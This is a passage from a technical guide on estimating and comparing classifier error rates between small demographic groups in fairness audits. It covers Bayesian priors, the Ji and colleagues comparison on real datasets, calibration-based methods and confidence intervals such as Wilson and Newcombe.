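All of these priors also assign zero probability to a rate of exactly 0%. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2024), in *On the Certainty of an Inductive Inference*, propose a way of assigning it a positive probability when no events have been observed, an idea they trace to Jeffreys. This might suit a fixed rule that can't produce a particular kind of error, but few auditors could rule out all future false positives from a statistical classifier.

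### What separate priors imply about the gap

Two independent uniform priors imply an average gap of 33 points because of the prior they create for the gap itself. For the gap to be d, where d is positive, group A's rate must lie between 0 and 1 − d, so that group B's rate doesn't exceed 1. This range has length 1 − d, and the same argument applies to negative gaps. The density of the gap is therefore 1 − |d|, a triangle with its peak at zero. The average absolute gap is

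2 × ∫₀¹ d(1 − d) dd = 2 × (1/2 − 1/3) = 1/3

and the probability of a gap smaller than t in either direction is 2t − t². For t = 5 points this is 9.75%. The probability of a gap larger than 50 points is 25%, so the auditor is in effect assuming that an enormous gap is more than twice as likely as a small one. Priors that are vague about each rate can therefore make strong assumptions about the gap.

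Reducing the priors' weight doesn't solve this problem. Under two independent Jeffreys priors, the average absolute gap rises to 41 percentage points, because each prior puts more probability near 0% and 100%. With two Beta(0.2,1.8) priors, the average gap is 15 points.

Independence is the other questionable assumption. Suppose the auditor learns that group A's false positive rate is exactly 10%. Under independent uniform priors, group B's expected rate is still 50%, so the expected gap is +40 points before anyone has labelled a case from group B. Most auditors would expect the same classifier to have a fairly low rate in group B too.

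### Priors that link the two rates

*A Puzzle of Proportions* (Dablander, Huth and colleagues, 2021) compares independent uniform priors with a prior that links the two rates. The linked prior gives a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 to both the average of the two groups' log-odds and the difference between them. A log-odds difference of 1 separates 10% from 23%, or 50% from 73%, so the prior puts more weight on smaller percentage-point gaps when rates are low. If group A's rate is 10%, the prior median for group B's rate is about 21%.

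Dablander and colleagues used both priors to calculate Bayes factors, which divide the probability of the data under one hypothesis (here, equal rates) by their probability under another (unequal rates). With independent uniform priors, every pair of counts in the example audit is equally likely in advance, so the observed pair has probability 1/(401 × 21), or 0.000119. If both groups share one uniformly distributed rate, the probability is 0.000235. The Bayes factor therefore favours equal rates by about 2 to 1, although the same independent priors widen the estimated gap from 10 points to 12.5. The data are less probable under unequal rates because the independent priors put so much probability on very large gaps.

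The two kinds of prior give very different results on data from published trials. Dablander and colleagues reanalysed 39 comparisons from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that had found no significant effect. The median Bayes factor in favour of equal rates was 12.3 with independent priors and 4.8 with the linked prior. In one trial, 15 of 493 women lost a pregnancy under one treatment for high blood pressure and 13 of 488 under another. The Bayes factor for this trial was 12.3 with independent priors, which is strong evidence of equal rates, but 1.2 with the linked prior, which is almost no evidence.

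The two priors can lead to opposite conclusions. In a trial of aspirin, 26 of 11,034 people who took a placebo had a fatal heart attack, compared with 10 of 11,037 who took aspirin. The data favoured equal rates by 20 to 1 under independent priors, but favoured a difference by 5 to 1 under the linked prior. Dablander and colleagues recommend the linked prior as the default for such tests. They also tried a prior that linked the rates without using log-odds, and found that it behaved much like the independent priors when rates were low, so most of the disagreement comes from the log-odds scale rather than the link.

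The estimated differences in the 39 comparisons barely changed with the prior. That is reassuring for trials with hundreds of patients in each arm, but the choice of prior can affect the estimate much more when a group has only 20 labels.

A link is also possible without giving up uniform priors for the individual rates. Irons and Cinelli (2023), in *Causally Sound Priors for Binary Experiments*, write the death rate under a treatment as

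θ₁ = (1 − e)θ₀ + s(1 − θ₀)

where θ₀ is the death rate without it, e is the probability that the treatment saves a patient who would otherwise die, and s is the probability that it kills one who would otherwise live. Two groups in an audit consist of different people, so e and s lose this causal meaning, but the formula can still link their rates. Irons and Cinelli's default prior gives e and s averages of 0.3. Each rate is then uniform, and the correlation between them is 0.4. If group A's rate is 10%, group B's expected rate is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 90%, or 34%. That is still high for most classifiers, but an auditor who expects similar rates can lower both averages to 0.05, which reduces the expected rate to 14%.

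### A prior for the worst case

Some statisticians choose a prior for its performance instead of as a description of belief. One example is the minimax prior, Beta(√n/2, √n/2), which Nguyen and colleagues recommend for the lowest worst-case error in a single rate. The derivation starts from the posterior mean under Beta(c,c), which has mean squared error

[c² + (n − 4c²)θ(1 − θ)]/(n + 2c)²

If c is √n/2, the term in θ disappears and the error is the same at every true rate. No estimator has a lower worst-case error. One that did would have to be more accurate at every rate, and therefore on average under this prior, but the posterior mean has the lowest average error under its own prior.

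For 20 examples, the prior is Beta(2.24, 2.24), and the root mean squared error is 9.1 points whatever the true rate is. The raw estimate is more accurate when the true rate is below 21% or above 79%.

The minimax prior is a poor choice for comparing unequal groups. Its weight is √n, which is 4.5 for group B and 20 for group A, so the groups get different priors just because the auditor labelled different numbers of cases. It raises the estimated gap in the example audit to 13.6 points. If both true rates were 10%, the average false gap would be 5.4 points, more than with any other prior considered here.

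### Can an auditor exploit the choice?

If an auditor can choose the prior, a developer or critic may suspect the auditor of choosing it to get a particular verdict. Suppose group B in the example audit had three false positives instead of four, and the classifier fails if the estimated gap exceeds 5 points. The estimate is 8.0 points with Beta(1,1), 6.6 with Jeffreys' prior, 5.0 with Haldane's and 4.5 with Beta(0.2,1.8). The classifier therefore fails only under the first two priors.

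An auditor can manipulate the result more by changing the weight than by changing the centre. With the original four false positives and a weight of 2, moving the centre from 0% to 100% changes the estimated gap from 8.2 points to 16.8, so the classifier fails wherever the centre is set. But with a centre of 10%, an auditor could pass it by raising the weight to 20. Using the raw estimate avoids this choice, but leaves more sampling noise than using a well-chosen prior.

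Fixing the prior before anyone sees the results stops the auditor from trying several priors and keeping the most convenient one, but it doesn't make the prior a good one. An auditor who commits to Beta(1,1) in advance will still tend to find a false gap. Someone who already knows roughly how the classifier performs could also choose a favourable prior and register it.

Zhu and Lu recommend reporting estimates under several priors, particularly when the choice is fairly arbitrary. In the example with three false positives, a reader would then see that the conclusion depends on the prior. But the priors have to include realistic alternatives. Beta(1,1) and Jeffreys' prior have the same centre, so agreement between them doesn't show that the choice of centre has little effect.

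A third safeguard is to justify the centre with outside data. Winkler and colleagues consider a new X-ray contrast agent that had caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. They centre their prior on 0.15%, the rate of serious reactions to the old agent, and judge that the new agent's risk is 95% likely to be below 0.75%. This gives Beta(0.042,27.96), with a weight of 28. With this prior and the 167 patients, the 95% upper limit for the new agent's risk is 0.11%, compared with 1.8% under the rule of three. An auditor could take a centre from the developer's earlier tests or from audits of similar classifiers, and a critic could check those figures.

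A prior that errs towards a high false positive rate makes a positive result look less likely to be correct. Winkler and colleagues became interested in this question when the newborn daughter of one of them tested positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the rule of three as a cautious estimate of the false positive rate, they put the probability that she had the disorder at 1.8%. With a Beta(1,999) prior based on information about the test and expert advice, the probability was 5.3%, about three times as high. Overstating the false positive rate in a small group could likewise lead doctors to dismiss correct alarms.

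### How much weight to give outside data

Outside data may come from an earlier version of the classifier or from a different population, so they should count for less than the same number of new labels. Hariri and colleagues simulated this by ranking eight updated models on 30 questions, using results from earlier versions as a prior. A few earlier results per question improved the ranking when there were few new ones. With 16 earlier results per question, the prior helped at first but made the ranking worse than using no prior as new results accumulated.

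A Beta prior keeps the same weight even when the data conflict with it. With a Beta(10,90) prior and 10 false positives in 20, the posterior mean is only 16.7%, although the observed rate is 50%. Fúquene, Cook and Pericchi argue that clinical trials should instead use robust priors, whose influence fades when they conflict with the data. One simple option is a mixture that gives equal probability to Beta(10,90) and Beta(1,1). After 10 false positives in 20, nearly all of the posterior probability is on the Beta(1,1) component, and the estimate is 50%. After 4 in 20, which is plausible under Beta(10,90), the estimate is 15.5%, about a third of the way from the 11.7% under Beta(10,90) alone to the 22.7% under Beta(1,1) alone.

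Ergun, Wang and colleagues ran a large-scale test of a weak prior with an outside centre in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (November 2026). They wanted to predict an AI system's success rate on a new benchmark from at most 31 labelled outcomes. They calculated centres from 17.7 million public evaluation results, including a separate centre for each of 301 models, and gave the prior a weight of 2. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) instead fit the prior to the tasks under evaluation.

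Ergun and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. They averaged it over tests with 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 labels. In a competition, their method scored 0.188, which is 24.6% lower than the 0.25 that a constant prediction of 50% would score. To measure the prior's contribution, they replayed the same labels with different priors on a public set of 79 pairs of system and benchmark:

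| Centre | Weight | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| From public results | 0.5 | 0.2082 |
| From public results | 2 | 0.2003 |
| From public results | 8 | 0.2094 |
| From public results | 32 | 0.2288 |
| 10% | 2 | 0.2420 |
| 50%, which is Beta(1,1) | 2 | 0.1996 |
| 90% | 2 | 0.2320 |

Centring the prior on public results did no better than using Beta(1,1). For 46 of the 79 pairs, the method had no usable centre for the specific model and used the overall average instead. That average was 50.7% in the full collection, almost the same as the 50% centre of Beta(1,1). The large improvement over a constant prediction therefore came from the new labels. By 31 labels, the choice of centre hardly mattered, and the scores with a weight of 2 all lay between 0.174 and 0.175.

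Centring the prior on 50% worked well because the public success rates averaged about 50%. False positive rates are usually much lower, so using outside data to choose the centre could help more in an audit than it did here. A bad centre also hurt the estimates most when there were few new labels, and in an audit the smallest group has the fewest.

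## Raw and Beta(1,1) estimates compared on real datasets

Formulas show when a Beta(1,1) prior should help, but they require the true error rates, which an auditor doesn't know. In a study of fairness audits, Ji and colleagues compared the prior with the raw estimate on real data. The prior usually made the estimated gap between groups more accurate, sometimes by 15 points or more. It did worse than the raw estimate mainly when one group was small or the classifier was almost always right.

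### The design

The study used six public datasets. The last column gives the group the paper treats as privileged and that group's listed share of the data.

| Dataset | Outcome to predict | Test examples | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | 10,054 | Race (86% White), gender (68% male) |
| Bank | Taking up a term deposit | 13,730 | Age (45% senior) |
| German | Good or bad credit risk | 334 | Age (79% aged 25 or over), gender (37% male) |
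| Compas-R | Rearrest within two years | 2,056 | Race (85% White), gender (70% male) |
| Compas-VR | Rearrest for a violent crime | 1,337 | Race (34% White), gender (80% male) |
| Ricci | Promotion at work | 40 | Race (65% White) |

Ji and colleagues trained four classifiers on each dataset without using the group attribute as an input: logistic regression, a multilayer perceptron (a neural network) with one hidden layer of ten units, a random forest of 100 decision trees, and Gaussian naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier. For each sample size, they averaged the absolute error over 100 random labelled subsets, taking the gap in the whole test set as the true gap.

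### Gaps in accuracy

The next table shows three of the 40 combinations of classifier, dataset and group attribute, with mean absolute errors in percentage points.

| Case | Labels | Raw | Beta(1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| German by age, multilayer perceptron | 10 | 34.6 | 19.8 |
| | 100 | 8.5 | 8.0 |
| | 200 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Adult by race, multilayer perceptron | 10 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
| | 100 | 8.2 | 8.5 |
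| | 1,000 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Ricci by race, random forest | 10 | 6.3 | 12.2 |
| | 20 | 3.9 | 8.5 |
| | 30 | 2.0 | 6.0 |

In the German dataset, a sample of 10 contains about two people under 25. The raw accuracy for two people can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and the prior moves it halfway to 50%. This removes much of the noise and cuts the error by 15 points. In the other two cases, the prior makes the estimates worse at 10 labels.

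The two methods converge as the number of labels grows. With 1,000 labels, their errors differ by at most 0.2 points in all 28 comparisons the paper reports at that size. At large sizes, the measured errors are somewhat too low because the labelled subset is part of the test set used as the truth. In Compas-VR, 1,000 labels are three-quarters of the test set, so the measured error is roughly half what it would be with a fresh sample of the same size from the population.

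### Gaps in false positive rates

The prior usually helped with false positive rates too. For German by gender with 40 labels and logistic regression, it reduced the error from 27.3 to 21.5 points. Compas-VR by gender is the main exception, again with 40 labels:

| Classifier | Raw | Beta(1,1) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 3.3 | 5.6 |
| Random forest | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 5.6 | 6.6 |
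| Gaussian naive Bayes | 12.8 | 11.7 |

Beta(1,1) estimates of the difference in error rates between groups can be more accurate than raw estimates and still be too far off to be useful. Ji and colleagues observe that, with up to about 100 labels, the Beta(1,1) estimates can be off by 10 or 20 percentage points, when the true difference is often below 10. An auditor who ignored the labels and always reported a difference of zero would often do better, since the error would only be as large as the true difference.

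### How often the raw estimate won

Ji and colleagues leave the raw estimates out of their graphs because they are "almost always worse" than the alternatives. Their own tables support a weaker claim. The supplement gives errors for both methods in 228 comparisons, counting each combination of dataset, group attribute, classifier and sample size separately:

| Gap in | Comparisons | Beta(1,1) more accurate | Equal to one decimal | Raw more accurate |
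|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 120 | 68 | 31 | 21 |
| True positive rate | 44 | 36 | 3 | 5 |
| False positive rate | 64 | 41 | 11 | 12 |

The raw estimate was worse in 64% of comparisons and better in 17%. These percentages omit cases where the raw gap was undefined, and leaving the gap undefined is a disadvantage of the raw method. Many of the differences are only a tenth or two of a point and could be noise with 100 runs. But the raw estimate was better by at least one point in 18 comparisons, 13 of which come from Ricci and from Adult grouped by race.

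The paper doesn't explain these exceptions, so any explanation is an inference from its tables. The formula for the false gap suggests two conditions, unequal group sizes and rates near 0% or 100%. Unequal group sizes alone are not enough, because the prior helped in every accuracy comparison on German by age, which has a 79:21 split.

Ricci fits the second condition closely. Suppose the random forest misclassified one of the 26 White candidates in the test set and nobody else. White accuracy would be 96.2%, and the true gap would be +3.8 points. Half of all samples of 20 would include that candidate and give a raw gap of about 7.7 points, and the other half would give a gap of zero. The raw estimate would be off by 3.8 points either way, close to the published error of 3.9. Under the same assumption, the error with 30 labels would be 1.9 points, and the published figure is 2.0.

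The Beta(1,1) prior gives poor estimates when accuracies are this high. If a sample of 10 contains seven White candidates and three others, all classified correctly, the posterior means are 8/9 and 4/5. The estimated gap is −8.9 points, which has the wrong sign and is off by almost 13 points.

Adult by race has less extreme accuracy but more unequal groups. Suppose a sample of 100 has 86 White people, for whom the classifier is 84% accurate, and 14 others, for whom it is 92% accurate. By the normal approximation, the mean absolute error is 6.6 points for the raw gap and 7.0 with the prior. The published errors for the four classifiers are 7.3 to 8.2 for the raw gap and 8.5 to 9.5 with the prior. The prior therefore increases the error, as calculated, but mostly by more than the calculated 0.4 points. With 10 people in the smaller group instead of 14, the calculated errors are 7.5 and 8.3,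 which are closer to the published ones.

The evidence from Compas-VR is less clear. A false positive rate of 10% would produce a raw error of about 9 points even if all 40 people were actual negatives, and three of the classifiers have smaller raw errors than that. Their false positive rates must therefore be low, and at low rates the prior should make the estimates worse. Naive Bayes has a much larger raw error and is the only classifier that the prior helps. But if 8 women and 32 men produced no false positives, the prior would create a false gap of 7.1 points, more than the 5.6 that the paper reports for logistic regression. The listed group shares may be part of the problem. White people are listed as 85% of Compas-R and 34% of Compas-VR, although both datasets come from the same Florida records.

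### Samples with nobody from the minority

If 14% of people belong to the minority, a random sample of 10 contains no minority members 22% of the time, and the raw accuracy gap is then undefined. Ji and colleagues mark undefined gaps in true and false positive rates with a dash, but they print a number for every accuracy gap and don't say how they treated samples with no minority members.

The researchers probably either left samples with a missing group out of the raw averages or drew replacements for them. The software can't have recorded the missing group's accuracy as 0%, because the gap would then have been wrong by roughly 80 points in those samples. That would add about 18 points to the average error for Adult by race, which is more than the published error of 16.5.

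This matters because the Beta(1,1) estimate is always defined. When a sample has no labels from the minority, it puts that group's accuracy at 50% and the gap at nearly −30 points. If the Beta(1,1) average includes these samples and the raw average skips them, the comparison at 10 labels is biased against the prior. This can't fully explain the exception, though, because a sample of 100 almost never lacks a 14% minority, and the raw estimate still did better at that size with all four classifiers.

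It is also unclear which group is the minority in Ji and colleagues' racial comparison on Adult. A plot in the published version labels the two groups "Amer-Indian-Inuit" and "White", but the first group makes up only about 1% of the dataset, so 1,000 labels would include about ten of its members. The raw estimate's error would then be around 7 points. The tables report 2.0 to 2.5, so the accuracy results probably describe a larger group.

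### Using the classifier's scores on unlabelled cases

Ji and colleagues presented the Beta(1,1) estimate mainly as a baseline for a third method, Bayesian calibration, which also uses unlabelled cases. Most classifiers give each case a score between 0 and 1, intended as the probability that the case is positive, and predict "positive" if the score is at least 0.5. If the scores were perfectly calibrated, 90% of cases with a score of 0.9 would be positive. An auditor could then estimate accuracy without any labels, because a positive prediction with a score of 0.9 would have a 90% chance of being right and a negative prediction with a score of 0.3 would have a 70% chance.

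Real scores are often miscalibrated, so the method first uses the labels to correct them. It fits a separate curve for each group, which turns a score s into a corrected probability:

f(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−c − a log s + b log(1 − s)))

If a = b = 1 and c = 0, the curve leaves every score unchanged. The prior favours values near these and similar curves for the two groups, so the estimated curve for a group with few labels also depends on the other group's labels.

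The next step applies each group's curve to its unlabelled cases. If the curve lowers a score of 0.9 to 0.8, for example, the prediction for that case counts as 0.8 of a correct answer. The group's estimated accuracy is

(number of correct labelled cases + sum of these probabilities) / (labelled cases + unlabelled cases)

and the estimated gap is the difference between the two groups' accuracies. The method repeats the calculation for 800 plausible sets of curves drawn from the posterior, which gives a distribution for the gap. For false positive rates, the corrected probabilities supply the expected numbers of actual negatives and false positives.

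With 10 labels, the method's mean absolute error was 5.0 points for German by age, compared with 19.8 for Beta(1,1). Its error was 3.9 points for Adult by race and 2.1 for Ricci. In all three cases, the method had a lower error than the raw estimate.

Ten labels can hardly determine two curves, so most of this accuracy must come from the prior assumption that the scores are roughly right. A sensitivity test by Ji and colleagues on Adult by race supports this. With 10 labels, making the prior on the curves ten times looser raised the error for the multilayer perceptron from 3.1 to 10.4 points, while making it ten times tighter lowered the error to 2.6. Sharing information between the groups' curves also helped, mostly for naive Bayes. On Compas-VR by gender with 40 labels, the error in the accuracy gap was 30.9 points with unrelated curves and 6.9 with linked ones, compared with 12.4 for Beta(1,1).

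### When the curve is wrong

The formula for f(s) allows only certain shapes. If the true relationship between scores and outcomes has a different shape, the estimate is statistically biased, and more labels won't remove the bias. Ji and colleagues prove that, for accuracy gaps, this bias can't exceed the average vertical distance between the fitted and true curves in one group plus the corresponding distance in the other. If the curves are off by an average of 3 points in one group and 2 in the other, the bias is at most 5 points.

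The results for naive Bayes on Adult by gender show this effect. The calibration method's error in the true positive rate gap was 11.7 points with 40 labels, 11.4 with 100 and 11.5 with 200. Over the same range, the error with Beta(1,1) fell from 21.1 to 13.4 points and was still falling. In a few comparisons, calibration no longer had the lowest error. For the random forest's accuracy on Adult by gender with 1,000 labels, calibration's error was 2.0 points, against 1.6 for the raw estimate and 1.5 for Beta(1,1).

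Bias also affects the intervals. Ji and colleagues calculated 95% credible intervals for the multilayer perceptron's accuracy gap in 1,000 samples of each size and counted how many contained the test-set gap. Across all datasets and sizes, coverage ranged from 93.1% to 100% for Beta(1,1) and from 91.4% to 100% for calibration. Calibration's coverage tended to fall as labels were added. On Adult by race, it fell from 99.9% with 10 labels to 92.3% with 100, because the intervals narrowed around a slightly biased estimate. In the 10-label case where the prior made the estimate worse, the Beta(1,1) intervals were wide enough to contain the test-set gap 97.7% of the time.

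### A later test and a more robust method

Gao and Gronsbell (2025), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, tested the calibration method independently. They simulated 10,000 audits with 400 labelled and 20,000 unlabelled cases. When the method's assumptions held, it was the most precise method they compared. When the scores behaved differently across groups and across a second attribute, it substantially underestimated the gap in true positive rates, and its 95% intervals contained the true gap only about 70% of the time. With 1,000 labels, coverage fell below 40%, so an auditor who collected more labels would have become more confident that the classifier was fair. The simulations included the raw estimate but not Beta(1,1), so they don't compare the two.

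Gao and Gronsbell's alternative, Infairness, also predicts the missing labels from the scores, but it uses a more flexible curve for each group and can add other information, such as a patient's age or insurance type. Because the fitting step includes the classifier's yes-or-no decision as a predictor, the predicted number of positives almost exactly matches the actual number among both the flagged and the unflagged labelled cases in each group. With enough labels, the estimated gap therefore approaches the true one even if the curve has the wrong shape. Prediction-powered inference, a related approach, adjusts the raw estimate for the difference between the model's average predictions on labelled and unlabelled cases.

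Gao and Gronsbell used 872 labelled and 28,766 unlabelled patients to audit a model that detects depression from hospital discharge summaries. Infairness cut the variance of the estimated gaps between White and non-White patients by at least 43.5% compared with the raw estimate, which would have needed about 1,540 labelled patients to be as precise. The 95% intervals still showed no significant gap in either true or false positive rates.

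Infairness assumes that the labelled cases are a random sample of the same population as the unlabelled ones, either overall or within each group. An auditor who has labels only for cases that drew complaints would have to correct for that selection. The method also needs enough labels in every group to fit a curve. In a simulation with 100 labels, about 40 of them in the smaller group, the intervals from Infairness and the other methods covered the true gap less often than intended. Group B in the example audit has 20 actual negatives.

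## Intervals, tests and verdicts when groups are small

When group B has only 20 actual negatives, the estimated gap needs an interval to show how far off the estimate could be. The most common interval is least reliable when labels are scarce. Several simple replacements work much better, but an auditor still has to decide what a wide interval implies for the classifier.

### Why the Wald interval fails

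The textbook interval, called the Wald interval, extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. For a single rate p = x/n, it is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The width of the interval for a gap depends on the square root of the sum of the two groups' variances, which are calculated from the observed rates. If one group's sample has unusually few false positives, the estimate of that group's false positive rate will be too low and the interval for the gap will be too narrow.

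If neither group has any false positives, the Wald interval for the gap runs from 0 to 0, as if the auditor knew the rates were equal. If group A has 40 false positives in 400 and group B has none in 20, the interval runs from −12.9 to −7.1 percentage points, because group B adds nothing to its width.

The interval can also include impossible values. With 20 examples, the lower limit for a single rate falls below zero if one to three of them are errors.

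*Recommended confidence intervals for two independent binomial proportions* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2011) concludes that the Wald interval for a difference performs poorly unless the sample is large. A large total sample doesn't solve the problem if one group is small. Suppose both groups have a true false positive rate of 10%, with 400 actual negatives in group A and 20 in group B. The 95% Wald interval then contains the true difference of zero in only 87% of samples. Nearly all the failures occur when group B has no false positives.

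### Why the bootstrap doesn't help

The bootstrap avoids the formula by resampling the labelled examples, but it treats the sample as if it were the population. If group B's 20 examples include no false positives, none of the resamples can include one, so the bootstrap interval also has zero width.

Ferrara and colleagues point out that resampling fails in other small samples too. When a category contains only one or two people, many resamples leave it empty, which makes the bootstrap distribution lumpy and its intervals too narrow and off-centre. Drawing more resamples doesn't help, because they add no information about people the auditor never labelled.

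### Wilson's interval for one rate

The Wilson interval avoids the zero-width problem by calculating the standard error from each candidate rate instead of the observed one. It keeps every θ that satisfies

|p − θ| ≤ 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ)/n)

Squaring both sides and writing z for 1.96 gives a quadratic inequality, and the ends of the interval are the two solutions of

(n + z²)θ² − (2x + z²)θ + x²/n = 0

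For group B's 4 false positives in 20, the Wilson interval runs from 8.1% to 41.6%, compared with 2.5% to 37.5% for Wald. With no false positives in 20, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 16.1%. It includes a rate of 10% because a group with that rate would have no false positives in 20 cases about 12% of the time.

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of this approximation. Its coverage is never below the stated level, but the interval is usually wider than necessary.

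### Newcombe's interval for the gap

Robert Newcombe compared 11 methods for the difference between two proportions in 1998 and proposed one of his own, as *Optimal confidence interval for the difference of proportions* (2023) recounts. His interval combines the two groups' Wilson limits, a construction that *Analysis of two Binomial Proportions in Non-inferiority Confirmatory Trials* (2022) also describes. If the observed rates are pA and pB, and the Wilson limits are lA to uA and lB to uB, it runs

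from (pB − pA) − √((pB − lB)² + (uA − pA)²)

to (pB − pA) + √((uB − pB)² + (pA − lA)²)

The lower end of the interval combines the distance from group B's rate down to its lower limit with the distance from group A's rate up to its upper limit, because the gap is smallest when group B's rate is low and group A's is high. In the example audit these distances are 11.9 and 3.3 points, which combine to 12.4, so the interval starts at 10 − 12.4 = −2.4 points.

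*The Elliptically Optimal Confidence Interval* (2026) proposes a new interval and compares it with Newcombe's and one other. Newcombe's coverage was the closest to the intended level for 68% to 90% of the pairs of true rates tested, depending on the group sizes. The new interval's coverage was well above that level when both rates were close to 0% or both close to 100%. Classifier error rates are usually like this, so Newcombe's interval is the better of the two for most audits. Existing methods also seem to leave little room for improvement. *Optimal confidence interval for the difference of proportions* searches for the shortest possible intervals for small samples and finds them only 1.5% to 5% shorter than those from the best existing method.

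### The Beta posterior interval

A Bayesian interval for the gap can be computed by drawing many pairs of error rates, one from each group's posterior, and taking the difference within each pair. The posteriors in the example audit are Beta(41,361) and Beta(5,17). The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences bound a 95% credible interval.

More draws make the limits more precise. The upper limit typically moves by about 0.7 points from one run to the next with 2,000 draws, and by 0.1 points with 100,000.

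The next table gives 95% intervals for the gap, in percentage points. The Agresti–Caffo interval is the Wald interval computed after adding two imaginary examples to each group, one error and one non-error, which is equivalent to a Beta(1,1) prior's contribution.

| Method | 40 in 400 and 4 in 20 | 0 in 400 and 0 in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | −7.8 to +27.8 | 0 to 0 |
| Bootstrap | −6 to +29 | 0 to 0 |
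| Newcombe | −2.4 to +31.8 | −1.0 to +16.1 |
| Agresti–Caffo | −5.2 to +30.3 | −4.4 to +13.0 |
| Beta(1,1) | −2.3 to +31.9 | −0.2 to +15.9 |

The Newcombe and Beta(1,1) intervals are almost identical in the example audit. Every interval in that column includes zero, so no method shows a significant gap.

With five false positives in group B instead of four, the Newcombe and Beta(1,1) intervals would exclude zero, while the Wald, bootstrap and Agresti–Caffo intervals would include it. An auditor should therefore choose the method before seeing the counts.

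### Coverage at particular rates

For a single rate, coverage can be calculated exactly by adding up the binomial probabilities of the counts whose intervals contain the true rate. The following figures are for 95% intervals with 20 actual negatives:

| True rate | Wald | Clopper–Pearson | Wilson | Beta(1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 98% | 98% | 82% |
| 5% | 64% | 98% | 92% | 92% |
| 10% | 88% | 99% | 96% | 96% |
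| 30% | 95% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

The Wald interval works at a false positive rate of 30% but fails badly at low rates, where samples with no false positives are common. The Beta(1,1) interval has a milder problem at very low rates. After one false positive in 20, it starts at 1.2%, so it excludes a true rate of 1%. Wilson's interval starts at 0.9% and includes it.

### A large simulation with 3 to 100 examples

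Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared these methods for tests of language models. The Wald interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of large samples are approximately normally distributed. The statistical problem is the same as in an audit, with a model's correct and incorrect answers in place of a classifier's.

They drew 100 true accuracies from a uniform distribution. For each one, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sample sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), making 80,000 datasets in total. They then calculated intervals for each dataset at 100 levels between 80% and 99.5% and counted how often these contained the true accuracy. Repeating the experiment five times with new random numbers changed the coverage by about a tenth of a percentage point.

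For a single accuracy, the Wald and bootstrap intervals contained the true value too rarely, especially in the smallest samples. Even with 100 questions, the 95% Wald interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. Wilson's interval and the Bayesian interval with a Beta(1,1) prior had coverage close to the intended level at every sample size, and Clopper–Pearson intervals were too wide.

Bowyer and colleagues then compared two models with independently drawn accuracies. In small samples, the Wald interval for the difference again had far less than its intended coverage, while the Bayesian interval had close to the intended coverage throughout. They mention Newcombe's interval as a better frequentist option but didn't test it, saying it is harder to implement and missing from standard software. Their results therefore support the Bayesian interval over Wald's but don't show whether it is better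 than Newcombe's.

The Bayesian interval also had an advantage in this experiment, because the true accuracies were drawn from the same uniform distribution that it used as its prior. When the prior is right, a 95% credible interval is guaranteed to contain the true value 95% of the time on average. Good coverage here shows that the calculation is correct, but not that the interval would work for real classifiers, whose error rates are seldom spread evenly between 0% and 100%.

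Bowyer and colleagues checked this by drawing the true accuracies from other distributions while keeping the uniform prior for the intervals. For a single accuracy, they used Beta(10,10), Beta(100,20) and Beta(20,100), which concentrate around 50%, 83% and 17%. The Bayesian intervals were too wide in small samples, but the problem faded fairly quickly as the sample grew. For two accuracies, they tried several combinations, including drawing both from Beta(100,20) and drawing one from Beta(100,20) and the other from Beta(20,100). They also fixed the first accuracy at 50%, 80% or 95% and set the second 0, 3 or 8 points lower, with 3,000 datasets for each pair. They report that Bayesian coverage was generally no lower than the Wald interval's and often better, particularly in small samples.

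These checks support using the interval when the prior is wrong, but only over the range of rates they cover. The most extreme fixed accuracy was 95%, an error rate of 5%, and the exact calculation for 20 examples shows that coverage can be poor at an error rate of 1%. The two models also always answered the same number of questions, so the experiment couldn't test for the false gap that Beta(1,1) creates between groups of unequal size. In the example audit, the interval is wide enough to allow for that gap. If both true rates are 10%, the Beta(1,1) and Newcombe intervals each contain zero about 96% of the time.

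### The frequentist case

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents evalstats, a package that chooses statistical methods for small tests of AI systems. It uses Wilson's interval for binary results, based on simulations with 12 true success rates between 2% and 98% and 2,000 datasets for each combination of rate and sample size. With 15 examples, 95% intervals contained the true rate 69% of the time on average for both Wald and the bootstrap, and 96% of the time for Wilson. Arawjo strongly advises against most bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 examples.

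The strongest evidence for the Wilson interval over a Bayesian one is its worst-case coverage. At the least favourable combination of rate and sample size, Wilson's coverage was 91%, compared with 81% for a Bayesian interval with almost the same average coverage. An average over many rates is of limited use to an auditor, who is assessing one classifier with one true rate in each group. If that rate is probably very low, Wilson's guarantee of reasonable coverage matters more than a Bayesian interval's good average coverage.

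Arawjo also argues that users may struggle to specify priors, that some Bayesian methods need heavy computation, and that many readers expect frequentist results. But in the simulations, the Bayesian interval based on Jeffreys' prior did about as well as Wilson's on average, and Arawjo chose Wilson partly for consistency with the rest of the package. evalstats also uses a Bayesian interval for differences between paired ratings on a five-point scale.

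The package is also of limited use for group audits. It reports no statistics for fewer than 15 examples, and Arawjo hasn't yet validated its intervals for differences between independent groups, the comparison an auditor needs.

### Changing the test with the size of the group

Ferrara and colleagues combine the two approaches, using a Wald test for large samples and a Bayesian test with a flat prior for small ones. They use the Wald test only if each of the four cells (combinations of group membership and decision) contains at least 30 people. A subgroup of 300 in which only 15 people receive a positive decision therefore gets the Bayesian test. If the same rule were applied to false positives, group B in the example audit would also get the Bayesian test, because its cells contain 4 and 16 people.

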